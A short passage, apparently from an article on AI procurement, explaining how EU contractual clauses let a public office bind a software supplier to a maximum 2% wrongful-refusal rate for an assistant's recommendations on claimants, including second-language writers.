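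The EU clauses offer a practical way to enforce the software company's share. In an annex, the buyer can set the required accuracy, which the supplier must maintain until the contract ends. The office could require that the assistant wrongly recommend refusal for fewer than 2% of entitled claimants, both overall and among second-language writers. If a new model raised the rate above 2%, the software company would be in breach even if it hadn't known about the change. That risk would give the company a strong reason to insist on a pinned version and to ask the model provider the questions that the office can't.
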